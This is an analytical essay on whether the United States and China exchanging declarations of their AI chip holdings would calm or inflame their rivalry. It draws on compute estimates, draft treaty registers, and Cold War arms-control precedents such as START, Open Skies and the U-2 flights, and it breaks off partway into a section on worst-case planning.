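# Whether revealing national compute asymmetries stabilizes or destabilizes AI rivalry

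## Compute declarations and the size of the US lead

A compute declaration is a state's official statement, to a rival or the public, of how much computing hardware for artificial intelligence (AI) it holds. The United States and China have never exchanged such statements. Some researchers want them to, usually as a first step toward limits on AI development, much as the nuclear powers once exchanged lists of missiles. Recent estimates mostly put American holdings at seven to ten times China's, and an honest exchange would replace these outside estimates with official figures from both governments.

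Compute declarations might calm the rivalry, because each side could stop guessing how much compute the other has. They might also push the weaker side to spend faster, hide more, or consider force. With no exchange of declarations to study, any answer has to rest on theory, older arms control, and indirect evidence from how the two governments behave now.

### What a declaration would count

"Compute" is processing capacity, and for AI it comes mainly from accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that AI needs. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training or running it means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. Most of these operations are independent of each other, so a chip that performs thousands at once is much faster than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators. Google designs its own, the TPU, and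 Huawei makes China's leading line, Ascend.

Developers use compute to train larger models, run experiments and serve customers. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 GPUs, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel* by the think tank CSIS, which cites experts who expect that number could reach the millions by 2030. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. In 2025, about half of that compute went to research and training and about half to running models for users.

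Models also need data and algorithms, but those are hard to count and easy to copy. Chips are physical objects from a supply chain with very few suppliers. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, dominates their manufacture. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues in an Oxford-led group, argues that hardware is therefore the input governments can most easily regulate and check.

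Accelerators differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) with the same computing power. There is more than one way to calculate this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. To compare chips that work at other precisions, it multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each input. The H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, and any other chip's score is divided by 15,840 to give its size in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI instead converts by each chip's highest rated speed at 8-bit precision, where the H100 runs twice as fast as at 16 bits. A chip that matches the H100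 at 16 bits but runs no faster at 8 would therefore count as one H100-equivalent under the draft treaty and half of one under Epoch AI's method. Two governments would have to agree on a method before they could add up their chips, and Huawei's engineers and Nvidia's might favour different ones. Rated speed also leaves out memory, networking and software, so it can misstate a chip's performance in practice.

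The draft treaty shows what a full declaration would contain. Each party would register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, which matter because linked chips can train a model together. Parties would file the register within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The treaty does not require parties to list owners, though a government that wanted to know who could use the chips would surely ask for that information. A declaration could also contain much less, such as a single national total.

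### Disclosure between equals

Diplomats would class a bare exchange of compute totals as a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers mutual suspicion without limiting anyone's forces, usually through an exchange of information. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, the states of the two Cold War blocs promised advance notice of military manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops, so that an exercise would not look like the start of an invasion.

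The closest precedent for declaring a stock of strategic hardware is START I, the arms reduction treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. The two sides exchanged the numbers, types and locations of their long-range missiles, launchers and bombers. A classified side agreement, which Scher and colleagues take as a model for their chip register, covered coordinates and site diagrams. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. START I also capped each side at 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, which went beyond confidence-building, but a compute declaration would imitate only the data exchange.

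In the treaty's data memorandum, the United States listed 10,563 warheads as of September 1990, under the agreed counting rules, and the Soviet Union listed 10,271. The gap was under 3 percent, and each side had to retire more than four thousand warheads to reach the common ceiling. Disclosure was fairly easy because neither government had to admit that it was inferior or give its rival a reason to think that pressure would now work. Each could also destroy the other several times over, so an error of a few hundred warheads in either direction would have changed little. The lists also held few surprises. Harack and colleagues point out that every nuclear arms control agreement before 1987 had relied on what each side could see for itself, largely by satellite.

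Unlike START, a US–China exchange of chip figures would require China to sign a document showing it behind by a factor of about eight. A ten-thousandth warhead adds little to the first few thousand, but no one knows of a similar point at which more compute stops mattering. START shows that rivals can exchange and verify sensitive inventories, but it provides little evidence about whether they would want to when the inventories are so unequal.

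### How large the gap is

Neither government publishes a national count, so the figures come from outside analysts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the world's leading AI chips, using sales data, company accounts and studies of individual data centres. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Institute for Progress, gives separate ratios for national use and for the leading labs. Two other pieces, both from late 2026, each give a single national ratio. One is Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, and the other is Dan Wang's *America and China*, an essay for Freedom Frequency.

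| What the estimate compares | US to China | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that the five largest US cloud companies own, against chips that all Chinese companies own | roughly 14 to 1 (71% of the world total against just over 5%) | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Compute of the top five labs | about 10 to 1 | late 2026 | Institute for Progress |
| National compute | about 9 to 1 | October 2026 | Parrack |
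| National use of compute | about 8 to 1 | late 2026 | Institute for Progress |
| National compute | about 7 to 1 | November 2026 | Freedom Frequency |

Much of the spread in estimates of the US lead comes from how each analyst assigns compute to countries. If an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chips count as American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use.

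Epoch AI's ownership figure is the most lopsided, although it compares only five American companies with all of China. Google held the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which puts that total near 20 million and the Chinese share a little above one million. The count leaves out smuggled chips and the overseas capacity that Chinese companies rent. An estimate of national use counts rented chips toward the renter's country, which is probably one reason the Institute for Progress arrives at a lower ratio.

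Comparing compute by location gives an even lower ratio, but the data are older and weaker. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. The still widely quoted split of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China comes from a dataset that Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They estimated that it covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing performance. The dataset includes only the clusters that researchers could find in 2025, so it is a poor guide to current national totals.

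The leading labs' access to compute has to be counted separately from ownership, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Together they used about 6.1 million, some six times what all Chinese companies owned, but the five labs compete with one another, and OpenAI's share was less than twice the Chinese total. If Beijing pooled the country's chips in one project while the American labs went on competing, the US advantage in a single large training run would be nearer 2 to 1 than 9 to 1. Parrack considers this possibility as the first objection to relying on the American lead, and puts the advantage of one leading US lab over a Chinese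 counterpart at only about 3.5 to 1. That figure and the Institute for Progress's 10 to 1 can both be right only if one or two labs hold most of the compute among China's top five, or if the two analyses count different things.

The error bars are also wide. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a range wider than China's entire estimated stock. The estimates therefore cannot distinguish a lead of seven to one from eight or nine to one. They do show that the United States has several times as much compute as China under every definition that compares the two countries as a whole.

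New production is more unequal than the existing stock. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith cited Institute for Progress estimates that US output in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares Huawei with Nvidia alone and makes assumptions that favour Huawei, including output at double the highest public estimate for 2025. Even so, it estimates Huawei's production at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese companies have also added to China's stock by buying Nvidia chips, and in April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export its H200 to China. Unless imports continue on a similar scale, a declaration in 2028 would probably show a wider gap than one made today.

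Compute figures don't measure how good each country's AI is. Wang estimates that the US has seven times China's compute, but that its best models are only six to nine months ahead. Chinese policymakers and companies have also put more effort into efficient models and spreading AI through the economy than into raw scale, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. If the two countries declared their compute, both governments would still have to guess how much it adds to AI capability.

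### Proposals that depend on declarations

Both of the main proposals from 2025 use declarations as a means to a larger goal. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and would require approval for runs above 10²². Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are, so the treaty needs a register of chips.

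Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, and they sketch a path that starts smaller. In the first stage, the United States and China would track their own chips and make "limited declarations" of the data. In the second, they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware behind them and the locations and capacities of data centres, and would notify each other before very large training runs. Binding limits would come only in the third stage. The sequence is a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, but it starts with disclosure without limits, the arrangement in which the size of the gap matters most. A state that revealed its weakness in the first two stages would get only information in return, without the limits on its rival that a treaty would bring.

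They also doubt that voluntary reporting would be enough. They expect that each government would assume the other was hiding chips, so their full treaty adds inspections and intelligence gathering.

Harack and colleagues argue that although it is nearly impossible to prove that no secret data centre exists, inspectors can test the specific claims in a declaration. Inspectors can also compare the declared total with an estimate of how many chips the country could have obtained, because the world's supply is finite. If sales and production records suggest a maximum of 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and inspectors find all of the one million the country declares, then no more than 200,000 can be missing. The bound fails if the country has a secret chip factory, though a state that spends heavily on known production has less money and fewer engineers left for a hidden one. Harack and colleagues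 do not say how many unaccounted-for chips a rival should tolerate, which they treat as a political choice, and they note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official talks have focused on other issues. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI a few days later, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that by early September Washington wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks. After that month's summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for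 AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

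The reported outcomes of these meetings include no exchange of figures on chips or data centres. An incident channel is also a confidence-building measure, but it does not require either side to reveal its strength. The governments may have avoided the harder subject of compute for that reason, but it is just as possible that AI-directed cyberattacks seemed more urgent and nobody raised chip counts.

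### What "stabilizing" would mean

Rivals can drive each other into an arms race that neither wants, a problem the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. When one state takes steps to make itself safer, its neighbours become less safe and respond in kind, and everyone spends more for no gain in security. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when weapons for the two look alike. AI chips come close to meeting the second condition. The same data centre can serve chatbots, help design drugs or search for security flaws in an enemy's software, and Harack and colleagues observe that its size and hardware reveal little about what its operators intend. A declaration can therefore correct a mistaken belief about how many chips a state has, but it leaves open what the chips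 are for.

Whether that correction steadies the rivalry depends on which of four outcomes one considers. The first is the speed of the build-up, meaning how fast each country adds chips and trains more powerful systems. The second is safety effort, meaning the time and compute that developers spend on testing and securing their systems instead of pressing ahead. The third is evasion, meaning how much each side smuggles, conceals or moves to places the count does not cover. The fourth is the risk of attack, including sabotage, coercion and open force. This risk includes preventive action, in which a state strikes now because it expects to be weaker later.

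Disclosing the size of the US lead could reduce some risks while increasing others. Chinese leaders who saw an official ratio of eight to one might give up on winning a race for scale and put more work into safety, while also ordering their companies to hide whatever chips they could. American leaders might feel secure enough to slow down, or might decide that such a large lead was worth exploiting. An accelerated build-up can be reversed at some cost, and hidden chips may eventually be found. But an attack on a rival's data centres could start a war between nuclear powers, so even a small increase in that risk could outweigh substantial progress on the others.

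## What each side would learn, and why the weaker side prefers secrecy

Most American AI hardware belongs to companies that publish accounts, so Chinese analysts can estimate it fairly well without any declaration. American analysts have much less information about China's hardware. An honest exchange would therefore teach Washington more than Beijing, and China, which has fewer chips, would have to give up more secrecy.

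### What each government would find out

The large American cloud companies report their capital spending every quarter and announce big data centres to customers and investors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that large AI projects are easy to detect because they need thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. It lists estimating a developer's capabilities from public information about its compute as one of the tools open to governments. Epoch AI uses this sort of information to estimate who owns compute, and a Chinese intelligence agency could do the same.

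Beijing would still learn a few things from an American declaration, which would narrow the wide error bars on outside estimates and might cover chips that the military and intelligence agencies run and no company reports. If the declaration broke the total down by developer, it would also show how much hardware each American lab could put into a single training run. But Beijing's view of the overall balance would barely change, because a total 20 percent above or below current estimates would still leave the United States far ahead.

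Washington has more to learn than Beijing. The estimates of Huawei's 2026 production that David Feith cited in testimony differ by a factor of more than two and a half, and companies that obtained Nvidia chips illegally have strong reason to hide them. A full Chinese register would show how many usable chips Chinese factories make, how many foreign chips got past American export controls, where the clusters are and who runs them. Any of this would help American officials who wanted to widen the compute gap.

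The two governments may not know their own stocks equally well either. China's industry ministry announced in September 2026 that it had achieved "integrated, coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide", according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Washington would have to collect the data from private companies. But the Chinese system may well miss smuggled chips, because their owners would want to hide them.

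### The figures China already publishes

China doesn't publish a count of its accelerators, but it publishes a national total for computing speed. Its "intelligent computing capacity", the official term for capacity that serves AI, had reached 2,185 EFLOPS by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. The ministry put the utilization rate of computing facilities at 71.4 percent.

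The official figures don't form a consistent series. The ministry gave 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing for the end of 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Eight months later, the head of the National Data Administration gave a figure equal to 780 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). China can't have built that much in eight months. The most likely explanation is that the two agencies counted at different numerical precisions. An H100, for example, performs about thirty times as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 64. Xinhua gave no precision for the June 2026 total, so a reader can't confidently convert it into chips.

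China's official compute total is still worth comparing with outside estimates. One H100 performs about one PFLOPS at 16-bit precision. The National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025 was 1.59 million PFLOPS, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it is a 16-bit figure, or 0.8 million if it is an 8-bit figure. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned the equivalent of a little over one million H100s at the same date, which is between the two. The match could be partly luck, because Epoch AI counts leading AI chips by owner, while the official total may include older hardware and leave out chips that Chinese companies keep abroad. But it suggests that the official total isn't wildly inflated.

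The gap between China's announced compute and its total on the Top500 list of supercomputers is very weak evidence of hidden AI chips. In April 2026 the ministry announced 1,882 EFLOPS. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared this with the Top500 total, which was more than 6,000 times smaller, but conceded that the two are not directly comparable. The Top500 ranks machines by their speed on one 64-bit test and includes only those whose owners take part, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference in units and from missing entries.

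The choice of method can also change China's apparent rank in the world. A 2022 Chinese compute index, translated by Georgetown's research centre CSET, gives two totals for 2021. It reaches 140 EFLOPS by counting data centre capacity, and 202 EFLOPS, or 33 percent of the world total, by counting servers shipped over six years, including 19.6 million general-purpose ones. A government that wanted to look strong could use the server count to claim a third of the world's computing power without falsifying any data.

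Even a total with a clear method would leave out most of what a rival wants to know, including the chips' types, locations, owners and connections to each other. A hundred thousand fast chips wired together could have the same total EFLOPS as a million slow ones scattered over fifty cities, but only the fast cluster would be much use for a large training run.

China also shows off individual machines. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the company Sugon exhibited a cluster of 100,000 domestically made accelerator cards, and Huawei showed its Atlas 950, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). A month later, a reporter from the state newspaper Global Times toured the Sugon cluster's hall in Zhengzhou. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, wrote that the cluster could meet 5 to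 10 percent of China's demand for AI output if it did nothing else. But even if every card matched an H100, the cluster would have less than 6 percent of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Chinese officials and state media acknowledge that the country is behind. The head of the National Data Administration said in 2025 that China ranked second in the world, and Li's article credits the United States with advantages in high-end chips and leading models. But the published rankings leave out the ratio, so China could be behind by 10 percent or by 90 percent.

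### Believing in a gap and admitting it

Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when two parties each know it, each know that the other knows it, and so on without end. The US lead in compute probably isn't common knowledge in this sense. Both governments probably believe the lead exists, but American officials can't be sure which figure Xi Jinping's advisers use, and the advisers can't be sure how much Washington has found out about Chinese stocks. A signed exchange of compute figures would remove much of that doubt, even if both figures were what everyone expected.

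China would lose some deniability. Today a Chinese negotiator can hint that foreign estimates miss much of China's compute, and coverage like The Star's makes the hint plausible. After a declaration, the American negotiator could quote Beijing's own figure back. If the figures became public, other governments could also read them, including those deciding whether to rent computing capacity from Chinese or American companies.

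The effect at home is harder to judge. Chinese readers already know that their country is second, so an official ratio would be more of an embarrassment than a surprise. Still, an official figure of eight to one is harder to ignore than a vague ranking, and Chinese leaders might feel they had to respond. In the United States, the same figure could help both people who think the lead is safe and people who want to press it. Neither public has seen such a declaration, so there is no direct evidence of how either would react.

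Acknowledgement can also be useful. Two governments can't agree on limits to their stocks while they officially dispute how large the stocks are.

### Open Skies, 1955

The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in July 1955. At a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the two superpowers exchange military information and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, a plan later known as Open Skies. According to Bohlen's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), the American record of what followed, Nikita Khrushchev, by then the dominant Soviet leader, was "100 percent negative". He told Eisenhower that the plan would merely confirm the fragmentary information both intelligence services already had. He also objected that it would leave both sides' weapons in place and even allow for more. Eisenhower answered that such knowledge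 would reassure people against surprise attack.

Khrushchev's son Sergei gave another reason in American Heritage's *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. "The Soviets' secret was that they had nothing to hide," he wrote. As he told it, his father worried that Western leaders might strike first with nuclear weapons once they saw how far behind Soviet forces were. The refusal made Western negotiators suspect that Moscow was hiding something very dangerous.

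This is a son's recollection, written long afterward, and Khrushchev would hardly have admitted such a fear to Eisenhower. But it fits what he said at the buffet. A government that knows it is behind has good reason to dislike having that confirmed, since its rival's uncertainty helps protect it.

The refusal didn't keep American cameras out for long. In July 1956 the United States began flying U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory, too high for Soviet fighters and missiles to reach. Soviet radar tracked them from the start, so both governments knew about the flights and knew that the Soviets couldn't stop them. Khrushchev's son recalled that his father was reluctant even to protest because he felt that the Americans "must be chortling over our impotence". Moscow did send a protest note in 1956, but Khrushchev didn't raise the subject when he visited Eisenhower at Camp David in 1959.

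Khrushchev made the U-2 flights a public scandal only in May 1960, after a Soviet missile had brought one down, and the Paris summit collapsed that month. Both governments had known about the flights for almost four years without publicly acknowledging them. Public acknowledgement clearly mattered, but so did the timing, since Khrushchev spoke openly only once he had a success to announce.

Outside estimates of compute, such as Epoch AI's, are the counterpart of the U-2 flights. They have already given Washington a rough picture, so by refusing to declare its compute, China mostly avoids confirming that picture and filling in the detail. The comparison is limited, because Khrushchev feared a nuclear first strike, and a chip shortage doesn't leave a nuclear-armed China open to destruction in the same way.

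### The Chinese case for secrecy

Chinese writers have defended military secrecy on similar grounds for years. In the state magazine Beijing Review, Teng (2012), in *Strategic Transparency*, argued that strong and weak countries can't be held to the same standard of transparency, because revealing its forces helps a strong country deter enemies but makes a weak one more vulnerable. Teng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, illustrated this with the "empty fortress", a story from a classic Chinese novel. A commander fools a much stronger enemy into thinking that his undefended fortress is full of traps, which works only because the enemy doesn't know how weak he is.

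An essay in China-US Focus adds that transparency "only comes as a result of trust". Confidence-building measures rest on the opposite idea, that sharing information builds trust. If Chinese officials share the essay's view, they will see a compute declaration as something to offer after relations improve, while American officials may want it as the first step.

The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro studied these arguments systematically. She wanted to explain why Beijing keeps its military affairs so opaque when, in theory, poor information makes war more likely. From more than 100 authoritative Chinese sources she drew four strands of reasoning, and she calls the explanation that fits them the vulnerability hypothesis:

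- The United States is inherently dangerous because it is a declining hegemon, a dominant power losing its position.
- Transparency raises the risk of war while one power is overtaking another.
- Transparency gives the opponent operational advantages, meaning information it could use in a fight.
- Only the strong can use transparency to strengthen deterrence.

These strands don't all apply equally well to chips. A national total would be of almost no use to an American commander in a fight, though a list of locations would be useful. The view of the United States as a dangerous declining power applies to any disclosure, and American export controls can only have strengthened it. The claim about deterrence fits best, because it would explain why China shows off a 100,000-card cluster but keeps its full inventory secret.

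Mastro's sources deal with military forces, and the arguments officials make in print may also hide less respectable motives, such as bureaucratic habit. But Chinese officials have repeated the same reasoning when foreigners pressed them for numbers. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's arms control chief, told a Russian newspaper that it was important for China to keep "a certain degree of ambiguity" about its number of warheads. He cited what he called hostile American policies and an American arsenal of about 6,000 warheads, according to Lo in *American hostility means China can't come clean on its nuclear arsenal*. He said China would join arms limitation talks only if the United States committed to cutting its arsenal to roughly China's level.

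In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office restated the government's position in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the country's first arms control white paper in twenty years. The office wrote that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions, and that openness about "intentions and policies" is the most useful kind. It also denied that any measure to reduce nuclear risk could suit every nuclear state. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, reads this as rejecting the idea that China should reveal more about what weapons it has and where they are.

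China does volunteer some information. The same white paper says China has reported its military spending to the United Nations every year since 2007 and notified relevant countries before a long-range missile test in September 2024. Beijing will publish totals it defines itself, and it may announce a single event, but it resists giving a rival an inventory. The national compute totals fit this pattern.

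### Whether growing strength will change this

If weakness justifies secrecy, a country should have less reason for secrecy as it grows stronger. Kardon (2010), in *China’s Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, thought this was already happening in China. As its forces improved, he wrote, the same logic that had justified wariness began to make openness a useful tactic. Since then, China seems to have displayed its weapons more than it has disclosed details about them. At a parade in September 2025, it confirmed for the first time that it can launch nuclear weapons from land, sea and air, as Rust (2025) notes in *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*. The number of warheads was still secret.

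*Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025) gives the fullest account of why the change is slow. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes an arms control tradition that China developed as the weaker party, which values secrecy and puts building up forces ahead of reassuring rivals. Chinese officials learned from the nuclear test bans to see arms control as a way for the superpowers to hold China back. By the time China signed the comprehensive ban in 1996, the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45, so the treaty froze a large American advantage in experience. Someone who remembers that history could easily see a compute declaration as the baseline for a future cap that would lock in the American lead.

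Wu thinks the tradition should now change. China's stockpile grew from around 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, by the public estimates he cites. He wants Beijing to treat preventing nuclear war as a shared interest, but he attaches conditions. Chinese strategists are unlikely to accept the idea until they believe their forces would survive a first strike, and Washington should restrain its own offensive and defensive weapons and accept that each country is vulnerable to the other. He says attempts to shame China into talks, like those of the first Trump administration in 2020, only confirm its suspicions.

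Clarke (2025), writing for the Australia-China Relations Institute, is less hopeful. He suggests China may consider arms control with the United States only after reaching at least parity.

If Clarke is right and China takes the same attitude to chips, a declaration is a long way off, since American companies are adding hardware many times faster than Huawei. On Wu's account, China could be open about its nuclear weapons sooner, because it needs only enough surviving warheads to deter an attack, and it can have those while still far behind in numbers. Nobody has identified a level of compute that would provide similar security. Chinese leaders might still become relaxed about disclosing chip figures if they trusted their nuclear forces to deter an attack whatever happened in AI. That trust would fade if they thought AI could help an enemy find or disarm those forces.

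### When checking a count exposes the country

Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general theory of the weaker side's worry in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Rivals could in principle avoid costly arms races by agreeing to inspections, which can expose cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely agree because the access that proves a state is keeping its promise also reveals things a rival could use against it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

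Their model has a state that might arm and a rival that watches it. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*. If it fails, the rival still detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when the arming state has opened itself to monitoring. The state will keep a promise not to arm only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*(*W* − *V*).

*S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which the watching state can use to reward restraint. *W* is what the other state expects from a conflict once it has armed, *V* is what it gets if its rival catches it, and *δ* discounts the future. The left side is the reward the other state risks losing by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

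The faster a state can arm, the more of its failed attempts its rival must detect for the promise to hold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *δ* is 0.9, *S* is 1, *k* is 0.1 and *W* − *V* is 5. If arming succeeds 10 percent of the time, the rival must detect at least 32 percent of failed attempts. If it succeeds 20 percent of the time, the rival must detect at least 86 percent.

The condition sets a minimum for *τ*, and security sets a maximum. As monitoring becomes more intrusive, the watching state learns more that would help it in a conflict, and at some point it would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. When the minimum exceeds the maximum, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they keep arming.

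Coe and Vaynman test this on three sets of cases, including a British one that closely resembles counting a country's chips. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The Admiralty noted in 1932 that Britain could accept the shortage only as long as other countries didn't know about it. Ministers worried especially about France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany and would have seen that the promise was worth little. An inspector could have done damage just by counting the stocks, without learning any technical secrets.

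Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still blocked inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was encouraging his overthrow at the time, and inspections of those places could have helped that effort. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons, much as Western diplomats had misread Khrushchev in 1955.

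The trade-off sometimes eases. In the early 1980s Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, because the United States had proposed access to almost any missile site at any time. They reached agreement in the INF Treaty of 1987, after settling on much narrower inspections. At one factory, for example, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. By then, Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. Vaynman has since argued in a book that political upheavals such as leadership changes can make governments more willing to risk exposing secrets through inspections.

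Two theorists chose and interpreted these case studies, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Still, the cases span very different periods and weapons, and the archives record officials making the argument in their own words.

How well the theory fits chips depends on what the two sides declare. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be mild when inspectors visit a few large sites run by civilian companies, and severe when the item is small, quick to move and hard to tell from civilian goods, or sits beside other secrets. AI hardware has features of both cases. Outsiders can find a large data centre, as spies between the wars could find a battleship under construction, but they can't see which chips are inside, and a company can move chips by lorry. Civilian firms run most of the sites, but in China some belong to state-owned companies such as China Mobile, and sites there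 may hold smuggled chips that Beijing would not want American inspectors to identify.

Disclosing only a national total carries little risk of attack, but Washington would have no particular reason to believe it. Evidence such as chip types, serial numbers and site visits would make the total more believable, but would also show Washington more of China's suppliers and weak points. This trade-off is a serious obstacle to a verified register and a small one to an unverified total. Even an unverified total runs into the British problem, because China might want to hide the total itself.

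Exchanging chip totals without agreeing to limits has a more basic problem. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state opens up in return for a share of what both sides save by not arming. Without a deal to limit arms, it stays closed and keeps arming. An exchange without limits offers China no such saving. Khrushchev made a similar complaint about Open Skies, that it would leave armaments as they were. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state volunteers any information that would help it, with or without a deal. China's showcase clusters are consistent with that assumption.

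Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about verifying something narrower, a ban on projects to build superintelligence. They think inspectors could police the ban because such a project would look different from ordinary AI work and be separate from the rest of the economy. A register of all AI chips lacks both advantages, since most of the chips it lists would be running ordinary commercial services.

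### Pooled and scattered compute

A national total also doesn't show how a country divides its compute, which can matter as much as the amount. A single large training run can use only the chips that one developer controls and can connect. If one country has nine times as many chips as its rival but splits them equally among nine companies, while the rival puts all of its chips into one project, their largest projects are the same size.

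More generally, the compute ratio between the two countries' largest projects equals the national ratio multiplied by the largest project's share of compute in the leading country and divided by the largest project's share in the trailing country. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses an older split of the world's AI chips, 75 percent American and 15 percent Chinese, and considers a scenario in which China gathers two-thirds of its chips, or 10 percent of the world total, into one national effort, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent of the world total. The American lead is five to one nationally but only between 1.5 and 2 to one between the largest projects. With a national lead of nine to one and the same shares within each country, the lead between the largest projects would be between 2.7 and 3.6 to one.

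Pooling would be difficult. Chinese companies use a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips that don't easily work together, the chips sit in many cities, and their owners need them for paying customers. The American labs could also merge or share hardware, which would restore most of the lead. Many uses don't require pooling. Running models for millions of customers, or testing many research ideas at once, works well on scattered chips, so for a country's economy the national total may be the better guide.

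But an American official who saw only the totals could easily overestimate the lead in a race to train the most powerful system. Either government could also pool its chips the week after a declaration without changing the number it had declared.

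## How disclosure could calm worst-case estimates

A government that doesn't know how strong its rival is usually prepares for a strong one. If the rival is weaker than assumed, the government builds more than it needs, and the rival may respond by building more too. A believable count of the rival's compute could interrupt this buildup early. This is the main reason to expect disclosure to stabilize the rivalry, and the effect is strongest on the state that is already ahead.

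### Planning against the high estimate

Planners lean toward high figures because the two mistakes they can make have different costs. Overestimating a rival wastes money, while underestimating one may lose a war or a technology race. Retailers face a milder version of this problem when they decide how much stock to order, and economists have a standard rule for it. The planner should prepare for a rival strength that the truth has a probability *q* of not exceeding, where

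*q* = *s* / (*s* + *e*).

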